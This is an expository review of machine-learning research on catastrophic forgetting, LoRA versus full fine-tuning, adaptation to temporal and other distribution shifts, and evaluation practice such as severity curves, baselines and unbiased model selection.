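Their simplest experiment shows why several solutions to one task can differ in this respect. A small network is given a handwritten digit, and its output is correct if it has the same parity, so any even output is correct for an even digit. Suppose the original model outputs "4" with probability 60%, "8" with 20% and "9" with 20%.

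| Model | "4" | "8" | "9" | Correct | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Trained, close | 74% | 25% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Trained, distant | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99% | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning tends towards the close solution. The model produces "4" three times as often as "8", and the program accepts both, so the ratio between them stays roughly the same while "9" disappears. Supervised labels might instead all be "8", which leads to the distant solution.

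#### The experiments

For the main comparison, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on old benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

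With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most of all when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp drops.

In the digit experiment, the network had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting meant losing that skill. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods (R² = 0.96). Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the internal activations 52% to 55%. So forgetting did not closely follow how far the features had moved, although the feature-distortion account of image models might suggest it would. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation.

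Two further tests support the idea that the answers used for training matter more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that solve the digit task with the least divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself.

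#### Objections and limits

A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but attributed this to its learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry questions. Reinforcement learning that used only correct answers behaved like the full version, while an offline method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results favour Shenfeld and colleagues' own explanation, although they come from one task and one model.

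The theory also does not fully match the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the correct solution closest to the original model. But the proof measures closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀), while the experiments mainly use KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the digit experiment, the proof's version predicted forgetting slightly less well (R² = 0.93). They also say they do not know why moving away from the original model on the new task damages old skills, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

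Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 94% chance that 64 attempts will all fail. A model is even less likely to guess the name of an unreleased product, so new facts need to come from the prompt or supervised data. Reinforcement learning suits skills at which the model sometimes succeeds.

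If two checkpoints do equally well on the new task, the one with the lower divergence has probably kept more of the model's old skills. The divergence cannot help in choosing a dataset, because it is only known once training has begun.

### Forgetting across genres, languages and tasks

Deng and colleagues studied how forgetting depends on the distance between texts. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only fiction. They then fine-tuned it on government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides or *Slate* magazine articles. Within each genre, they sorted the examples by similarity to the average fiction example and fine-tuned on groups of 10,000.

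For government, telephone and *Slate*, forgetting of fiction grew steadily as the fine-tuning examples became less like fiction. For travel, it stayed roughly flat. On a separate dataset that Deng and colleagues treat as a larger shift, forgetting also grew with distance. Their theory allows for exceptions like travel, because the loss depends on both how the old and new features align and how far apart they are. In some cases, fine-tuning on new data improves performance on the old.

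They suggest that fine-tuning data could therefore be matched to the size of the shift, for instance by selecting or reweighting examples by their similarity to the source, but they did not test this. However, the target examples most like the source may be the least useful for learning the target. Mixing in old examples might protect the old skill without limiting what the model learns about the target. The experiment also used standard fine-tuning of BERT, so it provides little evidence about learning from prompts.

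Fine-tuning a language model on one task in one language often helps it slightly with other tasks and languages. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine language models with LoRA on one benchmark in one language at a time, then tested each fine-tuned model on four benchmarks in eleven languages.

| Tested on | Average change, in points | Improved | Fell by a point or more |
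|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, other language | +1.25 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Other task, same language | +0.81 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Other task, other language | +0.78 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

A change of task was riskier than a change of language. Training on a task in another language achieved about 62% of the gain from training on it in the target language, which is useful where the target language has few labelled examples. Spanish gained the most from training in other languages, and Hindi and Bengali gained the least. Similarity between languages only partly predicted the gain, since Bengali gained more from English than from Hindi, its closer relative.

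The averages are small, and some of the gain on other tasks may come from practice with the answer format. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training on the truthfulness benchmark improved other tasks the most, but that training on other tasks most often harmed performance on this benchmark. Developers who need a model to be truthful should therefore retest its truthfulness after any fine-tuning.

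### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning depend heavily on the learning rate, as Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained models with about 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Before the experiment, they decided to call the methods equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference in balanced accuracy lay entirely within 2 points of zero.

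With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning of an encoder (a network that reads the whole text at once) reached 84.6% and LoRA reached 82.6%. The interval for the difference ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points, so the test was inconclusive. The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of the conventional rate, but using the conventional rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

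Alderete and colleagues repeated the comparison with the better rates and 15 random seeds per method. LoRA reached 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, and the interval now lay within the margin, so the methods counted as equivalent. Without the search for better rates, the first result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that LoRA is weaker. The gap was 2.7 to 2.8 points on a decoder, which predicts text word by word, but they did not tune the rates for that model.

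Training the decoder to write one sentence of explanation after its verdict also closed the gap, raising LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points. A sentence of equal length without content did not help. Since the explanation comes after the verdict, it cannot influence that verdict in use, so it must help by giving the weights more to learn from in training.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the many proposed improvements to LoRA. In more than 3,000 experiments on 22 language and image tasks, the learning rate mattered more than the other settings. With suitable settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. A variant's small advantage at a single learning rate, like PiSSA's in the radar study by Chelouche and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that the variant is better.

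#### When rank limits LoRA

The low rank of a LoRA update hardly matters if the model mainly needs skills it already has. In experiments by Gröger and colleagues, raising the rank from 1 to 64 changed average accuracy by only 0.3 points.

LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning when a model has to learn from a large amount of new material. Alderete and colleagues describe experiments by Biderman and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) on code and mathematics. At ranks 16 and 64, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning both in further pretraining on large amounts of text and in instruction training. At rank 256, it matched full fine-tuning in instruction training but not in further pretraining. Reproducing most of the change that full fine-tuning made to the weights required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

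For a square matrix 4,096 wide, LoRA trains 0.8% as many values as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 12.5% as many at rank 256. LoRA usually divides its update by the rank r, which makes the gradients shrink as the rank grows. Dividing by √r avoids this. If raising the rank brings no improvement, rank may still have been the limit, because a poor scaling or learning rate can hide the benefit. Longer pretraining can also slow LoRA, as it did in the experiments of Nwemadji and colleagues.

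LoRA may make up for its limits by forgetting less than full fine-tuning. He et al. cite earlier work in which LoRA changed the probabilities of individual tokens less than full fine-tuning did, and other work in which it forgot less. Both findings fit Shenfeld et al.'s KL explanation of forgetting.

#### The prompted model as a baseline

A model that is accurate on its training task can still be weak outside it. Alderete and colleagues also tested their small models on other collections of prompts and compared them with a prompted 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for the task. The small models were trained with the conventional learning rates.

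| Model | Training task | Adversarial prompts | Real chat prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Decoder, LoRA, verdict only | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, LoRA, verdict and explanation | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
| Larger model, prompted | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

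The last column covers harmless requests that sound harmful. The trained models flagged at least a quarter of these requests, which would make the models annoying to use. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the prompted model is about 20 times larger. But someone deploying a model could realistically face this choice, and the ranking on the training task would lead them to pick the wrong model.

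### Text that changes over time

Several kinds of shift can occur together as documents age, and no single signal finds them all. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, studied clinical notes from 2008 to 2019, European Union laws from 1958 to 2016, and abstracts of computer science papers from 1991 to 2025. They trained classifiers on the earliest period and used three signals to find later documents that might need attention:

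- Uncertainty: the classifier gives no label a probability above 50%, and its probabilities are spread out.
- Feature distance: the document's internal representation lies far from those of the old documents.
- Terminology: the document uses specialist terms that were rare in the old documents. Its score is the average of −ln p(c) over its terms, where p(c) is the share of old documents containing term c.

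Uncertainty flagged 26% to 28% of the documents in each collection. For each of the other two signals, Liu and colleagues always took the top 10%. Groups this small cannot overlap much, so the useful comparison is with the overlap expected if the signals were independent.

| Flagged by both | Clinical notes | EU laws | Abstracts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and feature distance | 6.09% | 8.03% | 4.38% | About 2.7% |
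| Uncertainty and terminology | 3.05% | 4.48% | 2.71% | About 2.7% |
| Feature distance and terminology | 0.37% | 1.49% | 1.45% | 1% |

Uncertainty and feature distance overlap about two to three times as much as expected by chance, so they partly detect the same change. Terminology is close to independent of uncertainty, except in the laws. In the clinical notes, terminology and feature distance pick out almost entirely different documents, since a note can use new medical terms and still have a small feature distance.

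Liu and colleagues' figures do not fully support their claim that all three signals rise over time. The average terminology score rose every year from 2021 to 2025 in the abstracts, but in the laws it rose from 1.54 in 2011 to 1.60 in 2013 and was back at 1.53 by 2015. Age alone is therefore an unreliable measure of how unusual the language has become.

#### Using the signals to adapt

Their method, KARITA, needs no labels for the new documents. For each flagged document, it finds the three most similar old documents, which have labels, and replaces some of their terms with synonyms. These come from a specialist thesaurus and, outside the clinical data, also from a language model. KARITA then fine-tunes the classifier on the edited documents. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and counts rare labels as much as common ones.

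| Method | Clinical notes | EU laws | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.7 | 46.8 | 34.9 |
| EATA | 28.0 | 48.0 | 27.6 |
| SAR | 36.7 | 48.3 | 38.1 |
| KARITA, random documents | 49.3 | 48.8 | 31.0 |
| KARITA, uncertainty only | 42.5 | 55.0 | 42.6 |
| KARITA, feature distance only | 51.6 | 44.6 | 23.0 |
| KARITA, terminology only | 40.9 | 50.5 | 29.7 |
| KARITA, all three signals | 52.1 | 56.2 | 49.8 |
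| Training on labelled new documents | 65.8 | 71.7 | 65.5 |

Feature distance was the best single signal for clinical notes and the worst for the other two collections. Combining all three signals worked best on every collection, although part of this lead may come from selecting more documents. EATA and SAR, which helped with corrupted images, made the clinical classifier perform worse than it did without adaptation. Entropy minimisation may help little when the problem is a new term for an old disease.

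Labels for new documents would still add 14 to 16 points. Synonyms cannot close all of that gap because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, KARITA does not handle new concepts or changed label definitions. The clinical notes may contain such changes, since hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes during the period, and converting the old codes may have altered what some labels mean.

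### Training on a single puzzle

Some new tasks come with only two or three examples, and abstract puzzles of coloured grids are the standard case. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to one more input. Every puzzle has its own rule, so training on other puzzles can teach general skills but not the rule for a new one.

In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues made test-time training a well-known approach to these puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. For a puzzle with three examples, it works as follows:

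1. Hide the output of one example and use the other two as the prompt. Doing this for each example in turn gives three small training problems with known answers.
2. Rotate and reflect the grids, treating every grid within a problem in the same way. The eight possible orientations turn three problems into 24, and swapping colours gives many more.
3. Train a small LoRA adapter on these problems, solve the real puzzle with it, and then discard it.

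Unlike Tent, this method learns from correct answers, because the examples include their outputs. It also combines prompting with fine-tuning. The prompt still contains examples, and the adapter is trained beforehand on problems with nearly the same rule.

Newer general models have far surpassed the 2024 scores on the original puzzles, but the procedure remains an option for other tasks with very few examples, if one knows which changes preserve the rule. Rotating a grid preserves it in most puzzles, for example, but reversing the order of the words in a contract would destroy the contract's meaning. The procedure also requires a separate training run for every new task, which is hard to justify if a prompt with the same examples already works.

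## Testing the adapted model at several strengths of shift

Suppose model A classifies 95% of camera images correctly in mild fog, 90% in medium fog and 40% in dense fog, while model B scores 80%, 75% and 70%. Both average 75%, but they suit different uses. Model A is 15 points ahead in mild and medium fog and 30 points behind in dense fog, so it makes fewer errors overall only if less than a third of the images show dense fog. If errors in dense fog are dangerous, model B may be the better choice even when such fog is rare.

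A severity curve plots accuracy against the strength of one kind of shift. It shows differences that an average or a test at a single strength would hide.

### How quickly accuracy can fall

Li, Hong and colleagues measured such curves for handwritten digits in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023). They made eleven versions of the digits, from level 0 (clean) to level 10, by adding random noise in equal steps. They then trained networks on levels 0 and 1 only, using the ordinary method and more than 20 algorithms designed to make models robust to unseen shifts.

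The table covers ordinary training and three of these algorithms. Mixup trains on blends of images from different noise levels, VREx penalises differences in loss between the levels, and spectral decoupling penalises very large class scores. For each algorithm, Li and colleagues trained 20 models with different settings and random starts, and averaged the three that did best at level 4. The small network has 0.37 million parameters, and ResNet-50 has about 25 million.

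| Training | Small, level 4 | Small, level 5 | Small, level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | ResNet-50, level 5 | ResNet-50, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

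With ordinary training, the small network lost 30 points when the noise increased by one level. ResNet-50 had a similar drop later, losing 29 points between levels 5 and 6. The best three of 20 models at level 4 were probably helped by luck at that level, which explains a little of the drop after it, but luck can't explain drops this large.

Rankings also changed with severity. Models that were best under mild noise were often clearly worse than others under strong noise, and the same happened with photographs that Li and colleagues darkened and made grainy. They explain this by arguing that models can classify clean digits equally well using different features. Heat maps of the most influential image regions suggested that an ordinarily trained model relied on small local details, which are highly predictive until noise destroys them, while a model trained with another algorithm relied more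 on the digit's overall shape. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a few example images from two models.

It also doesn't explain why Mixup was far better than ordinary training on the small network and far worse on ResNet-50. The algorithm may cause a larger network to learn different features, or it may need different settings on a larger network. Results on ResNet-50 were also unstable. For one algorithm, the standard deviation at level 4 was almost 20 points, even among the three selected models. Whatever the cause, a comparison on a small network is a poor basis for choosing an algorithm for a large one.

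#### When training on strong shifts protects against mild ones

Training on the worst expected conditions does not always prepare a model for milder ones. Li and colleagues tested this by training on clean images plus images from one shifted level. Models trained on strong noise also did well under mild noise, but adding strongly rotated digits could make a model worse on slightly rotated ones than training on upright digits alone. For low light, adding moderately dark photographs protected against milder darkness, while adding the darkest ones lowered accuracy on mildly dark photographs and on clean ones.

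A likely reason is that strong noise forces a network to use the overall shape of a digit, which is also visible under mild noise. With rotation, the network can learn upright digits and digits turned by 80 degrees as two separate sets of shapes, neither of which matches a digit turned by 20 degrees. So training on a strong shift should help with milder ones when the same features work for both. Since this is hard to know in advance, the intermediate levels need their own tests.

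#### CLIP under mild shifts

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on frozen CLIP features and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same digits. Both did equally well on clean digits, but at the first level of noise, CLIP's ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind the networks trained from scratch. Its transformer version also fell behind, but by somewhat less. Under rotation, the pretrained models were slightly worse at mild and moderate angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained many rotated objects but very few images with this kind of noise.

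The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the networks trained from scratch had every weight adjusted, while the probes were trained on frozen features. A fully fine-tuned CLIP might have been less fragile. Adding slightly noisy digits to the probe's training data sometimes helped a lot, so the frozen features still contained useful information. On 15 bird species from ImageNet, models pretrained on ImageNet were more robust to noise and low resolution than CLIP was, but that test favours them because they had already been trained on those species.

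### Newer models

The ranking of more recent classifiers also changes as severity rises. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 of them on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes, with 14 shifts such as snow, fog and painting style. To control severity, they trained LoRA adapters for an image generator and multiplied the adapters' weights by a number s. Raising s gradually adds snow to a scene, for example, while mostly preserving the object. They also used automatic filters to remove images that no longer showed the right class. In a check by human viewers, about 1% of the remaining images were still wrong.

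The ranking of the classifiers stayed the same at every severity for cartoon style, but for painting style a standard vision transformer was best at low severity and fell behind at high severity. Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest s at which a classifier misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but classifiers failed on many cartoon images at about s = 1.5, perhaps because ImageNet has a separate class for comic books. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each severity instead of one average.

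The traffic audit by Bishi and colleagues found a similar problem in one of its nine shifts. On LargeST-SD weekends, five of the 15 possible pairs of forecasting models swapped places, and Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth out of six. In the other eight shifts, the ranking hardly changed. Neither study adapted the models to the target or covered the largest current models, but the results still suggest that a newer model may lose its lead when conditions change.

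### Whether any method wins everywhere

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. They studied three kinds of shift, in which the training data contained a spurious correlation, had few examples of some condition, or had no examples of it. The test data always contained every condition equally often.

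No method was always best. Under spurious correlations, the most consistent method was to train a second network to change one property of an image, such as its colour, and add the altered images to the training data. When examples of a condition were rare, pretraining on ImageNet was best. For unseen conditions, pretraining and simple image alterations such as random cropping generally did best.

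Results varied widely around these averages from one dataset to another. Pretraining did best on the four datasets of simple objects, but not on tissue images from new hospitals or photographs from new wildlife cameras. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets and harmful on tissue images, where colour probably carries useful information. Results also depended on which label the model had to predict. On a dataset of coloured shapes, every method recognised colours perfectly on unseen shapes, but not shapes in unseen colours.

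Most of the 19 methods change the original training instead of adapting a finished model, so their ranking is of little help in choosing an adaptation method. The finding that no method is best in general probably applies more widely. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the dataset alone is not enough to predict which method will work, and they recommend testing methods under the conditions in which they will be used.

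### A test protocol

#### Baselines

The first test is to score the unadapted model on the same target examples as the adapted one. If the adapted model does not do better, there is no reason to use it.

The next step is to train an identical network from scratch on the available target labels. If it does as well as the adapted model, the source model adds nothing. If the benchmark has plenty of target labels, the comparison also shows how much accuracy the adapted model still lacks. Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data*, used both baselines to test a method that adjusts each image until the classifier becomes more confident. The method beat the unadapted classifier on darkened, overexposed and low-contrast CIFAR-10 images. It matched a network trained on labelled target images when the photographs were too dark, but not when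 they were overexposed, since no adjustment can restore lost colour. Comparing it only with the unadapted classifier would have shown an improvement in both cases and missed this limit.

The performance of a network trained on target data is not always an upper limit for an adapted model. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) found that on some medical datasets such a network did worse than the unadapted model, possibly because the target data had too few examples or too few patients with the disease.

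Some conditions are also harder for every model. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of moving objects, therefore compares each model with a counterpart trained without the controlled shift. If both do badly on the same cases, those cases are hard. If only the model trained with the shift does badly, the shift is the more likely cause.

#### Severities and combinations

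Each expected shift needs at least a mild, a medium and a strong test, plus one beyond the worst expected condition. If accuracy drops sharply between two levels, adding levels between them helps locate the drop. In the digit experiment, the small network lost 51 points of accuracy between levels 4 and 6, and the test at level 5 showed that more than half of that loss had already happened by then.

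Researchers can also vary severity for shifts other than image corruption, though it is harder. For spurious correlations, they can change how many training examples follow the correlation. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) tested three strengths this way and found that models pretrained without labels had their clearest advantage at the strongest. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark for language models that learn from unrepresentative samples, varies the size of the sample and how strongly the relation between a feature and the answer changes.

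If a summary score is necessary, the geometric mean is a better choice than the ordinary mean because it penalises a collapse more. *ControlledShifts* uses it to combine scores. For the two models in fog, it is 70% for model A and 75% for model B. It doesn't show where the failure occurs, so it should accompany the curve.

At least one test should combine several shifts, because separate tests may miss failures that appear only in combination. In the robot experiments by Syed and colleagues, when all the changes occurred together, updating only the most affected region did worse than spreading the update evenly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises stating which changes a test covered and how severe they were, and limiting claims of robustness to those.

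#### A second site and the old task

A model adapted to one hospital may have learned the peculiarities of that hospital's scanner. Testing it at a second hospital, without further training, shows whether the improvement carries over, as testing in a second scene did for the robot policies. No data from the second hospital should influence the training or the settings.

The old tests should also be rerun on the adapted model if anyone will still use it for the old task. Even if nobody will, the model still needs testing under mild conditions, because they can return. A camera adapted to fog, for example, will also have to work in clear weather. Test-time adaptation slightly lowered accuracy under some mild corruptions.

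#### Repeated runs

A single training run can make a method look better or worse than it is. Suppose two methods differ by 2 points and each has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. After five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is still about 1.9 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Wiles and colleagues used five random seeds. For rare conditions and spurious correlations, they also drew a new sample of the scarce examples each time, which matters because a handful of examples can be unusually good or bad.

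Training a model repeatedly does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of test data. Bishi and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by resampling their data. When they resampled the road sensors, the weekend ranking of the models never changed in 1,000 attempts, which made the result look certain. When they resampled whole days, the agreement between the weekday and weekend rankings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Traffic on the same day affects many sensors at once, so extra sensors add less information than extra days. Similarly, a hospital should resample patients instead of individual images.

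### The bias from choosing settings on target data

Adaptation methods have settings such as the learning rate and the stopping point. Researchers often try many combinations and report the one with the highest accuracy on the target data, which is called oracle selection. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, rejects this as a way to compare methods, because using the test data to choose settings can leak information and make the results too optimistic.

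One reason is luck. If 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 87% on average on a test of 100 examples. Choosing the version on some examples and scoring it on others removes this bias. With few labels, *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) uses cross-fitting: it divides the data into five parts and scores each part with settings chosen on the other four.

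The other reason is that the labels may not exist in practice. Cross-fitting does not solve this, because choosing settings on four fifths of the data still requires labels for that portion.

#### How large the bias can be

Xiong and colleagues compared oracle selection with 13 rules that choose a model without target labels, for example by its confidence or its accuracy on source data. Their tests covered brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images, with ten adaptation algorithms and over 80,000 trained models. The table gives balanced accuracy on the target, averaged over eleven shifts.

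| How they chose the model | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels for 5 brain scans, or 1% of the other images | 74.8% |
| Average of predictions from models chosen by all the rules | 78.0% |
| Best label-free rule for each shift | 78.2% |
| Labels for 25 brain scans, or 5% of the other images | 79.5% |
| All target labels (oracle) | 84.5% |

The best label-free rule for each shift fell short of the oracle by 6.4 points on average and by up to 10.6. The gap could be larger in practice, because finding that rule also required target labels. No rule was consistently reliable. One ranked the versions of one algorithm almost correctly (a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy) but tended to rank the versions of another in the wrong order (−0.42).

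Part of the gap is probably luck, however, because Xiong and colleagues seem to have used the same target labels to choose the oracle model and to score it. For the brain scans, they had more than a thousand candidates and only about 100 scans in each validation set, so 84.5% probably overstates what even perfect selection could achieve.

The rule used to select a version of each model can change whether an adaptation method appears to help. In one transfer between two collections of brain scans, the adaptation algorithm MCC scored 89.9% and the unadapted model 88.2% when versions were selected using target labels. With a common label-free rule, MCC scored 76.2% and the unadapted model 84.2%. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same realistic rule for both models.

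#### Choosing settings with what is available

Source data can be a misleading substitute for shifted data. On one task in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), the networks chosen by ordinary validation were only a quarter as wide as those that did best in deployment. Bishi and colleagues' adapter for Chronos-2 reduced the loss on weekday validation data by 13.1% but raised it on weekends by 8.3%. Before training the adapter, they had registered a prediction that it would help on weekends.

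With several source sites, one can train on some and validate on another. This tests the model on an unfamiliar site, but the result is a good guide to performance on the target only if the held-out site resembles it. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested selection rules that account for differences between source sites and did not find reliable improvements on the target.

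A few target labels are often the better option, provided that they count towards the method's labelling budget. Sahoo and colleagues counted validation labels this way for their fine-tuning baselines, reserving a fifth of the labelled images for validation. Their label-free method beat full fine-tuning when there were fewer than 1,000 labels, and last-layer training when there were fewer than 4,000. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) uses a separate labelled set only for choosing settings, and cites earlier work that labelled 300 target images to do this. A method that needs 300 labels to choose its settings is not label-free in practice, even if it never trains on them, and should be compared with fine-tuning on the same 300 labels.

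Oracle results are still useful as an upper limit if the report labels them clearly. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* uses one to show that a selection score captured only 4.5% of the possible improvement. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its method on the target test set, as earlier work had, then repeated the comparison with validation sets made from source images, some of them artificially altered. Its method still performed better, which is more convincing than the oracle result alone.
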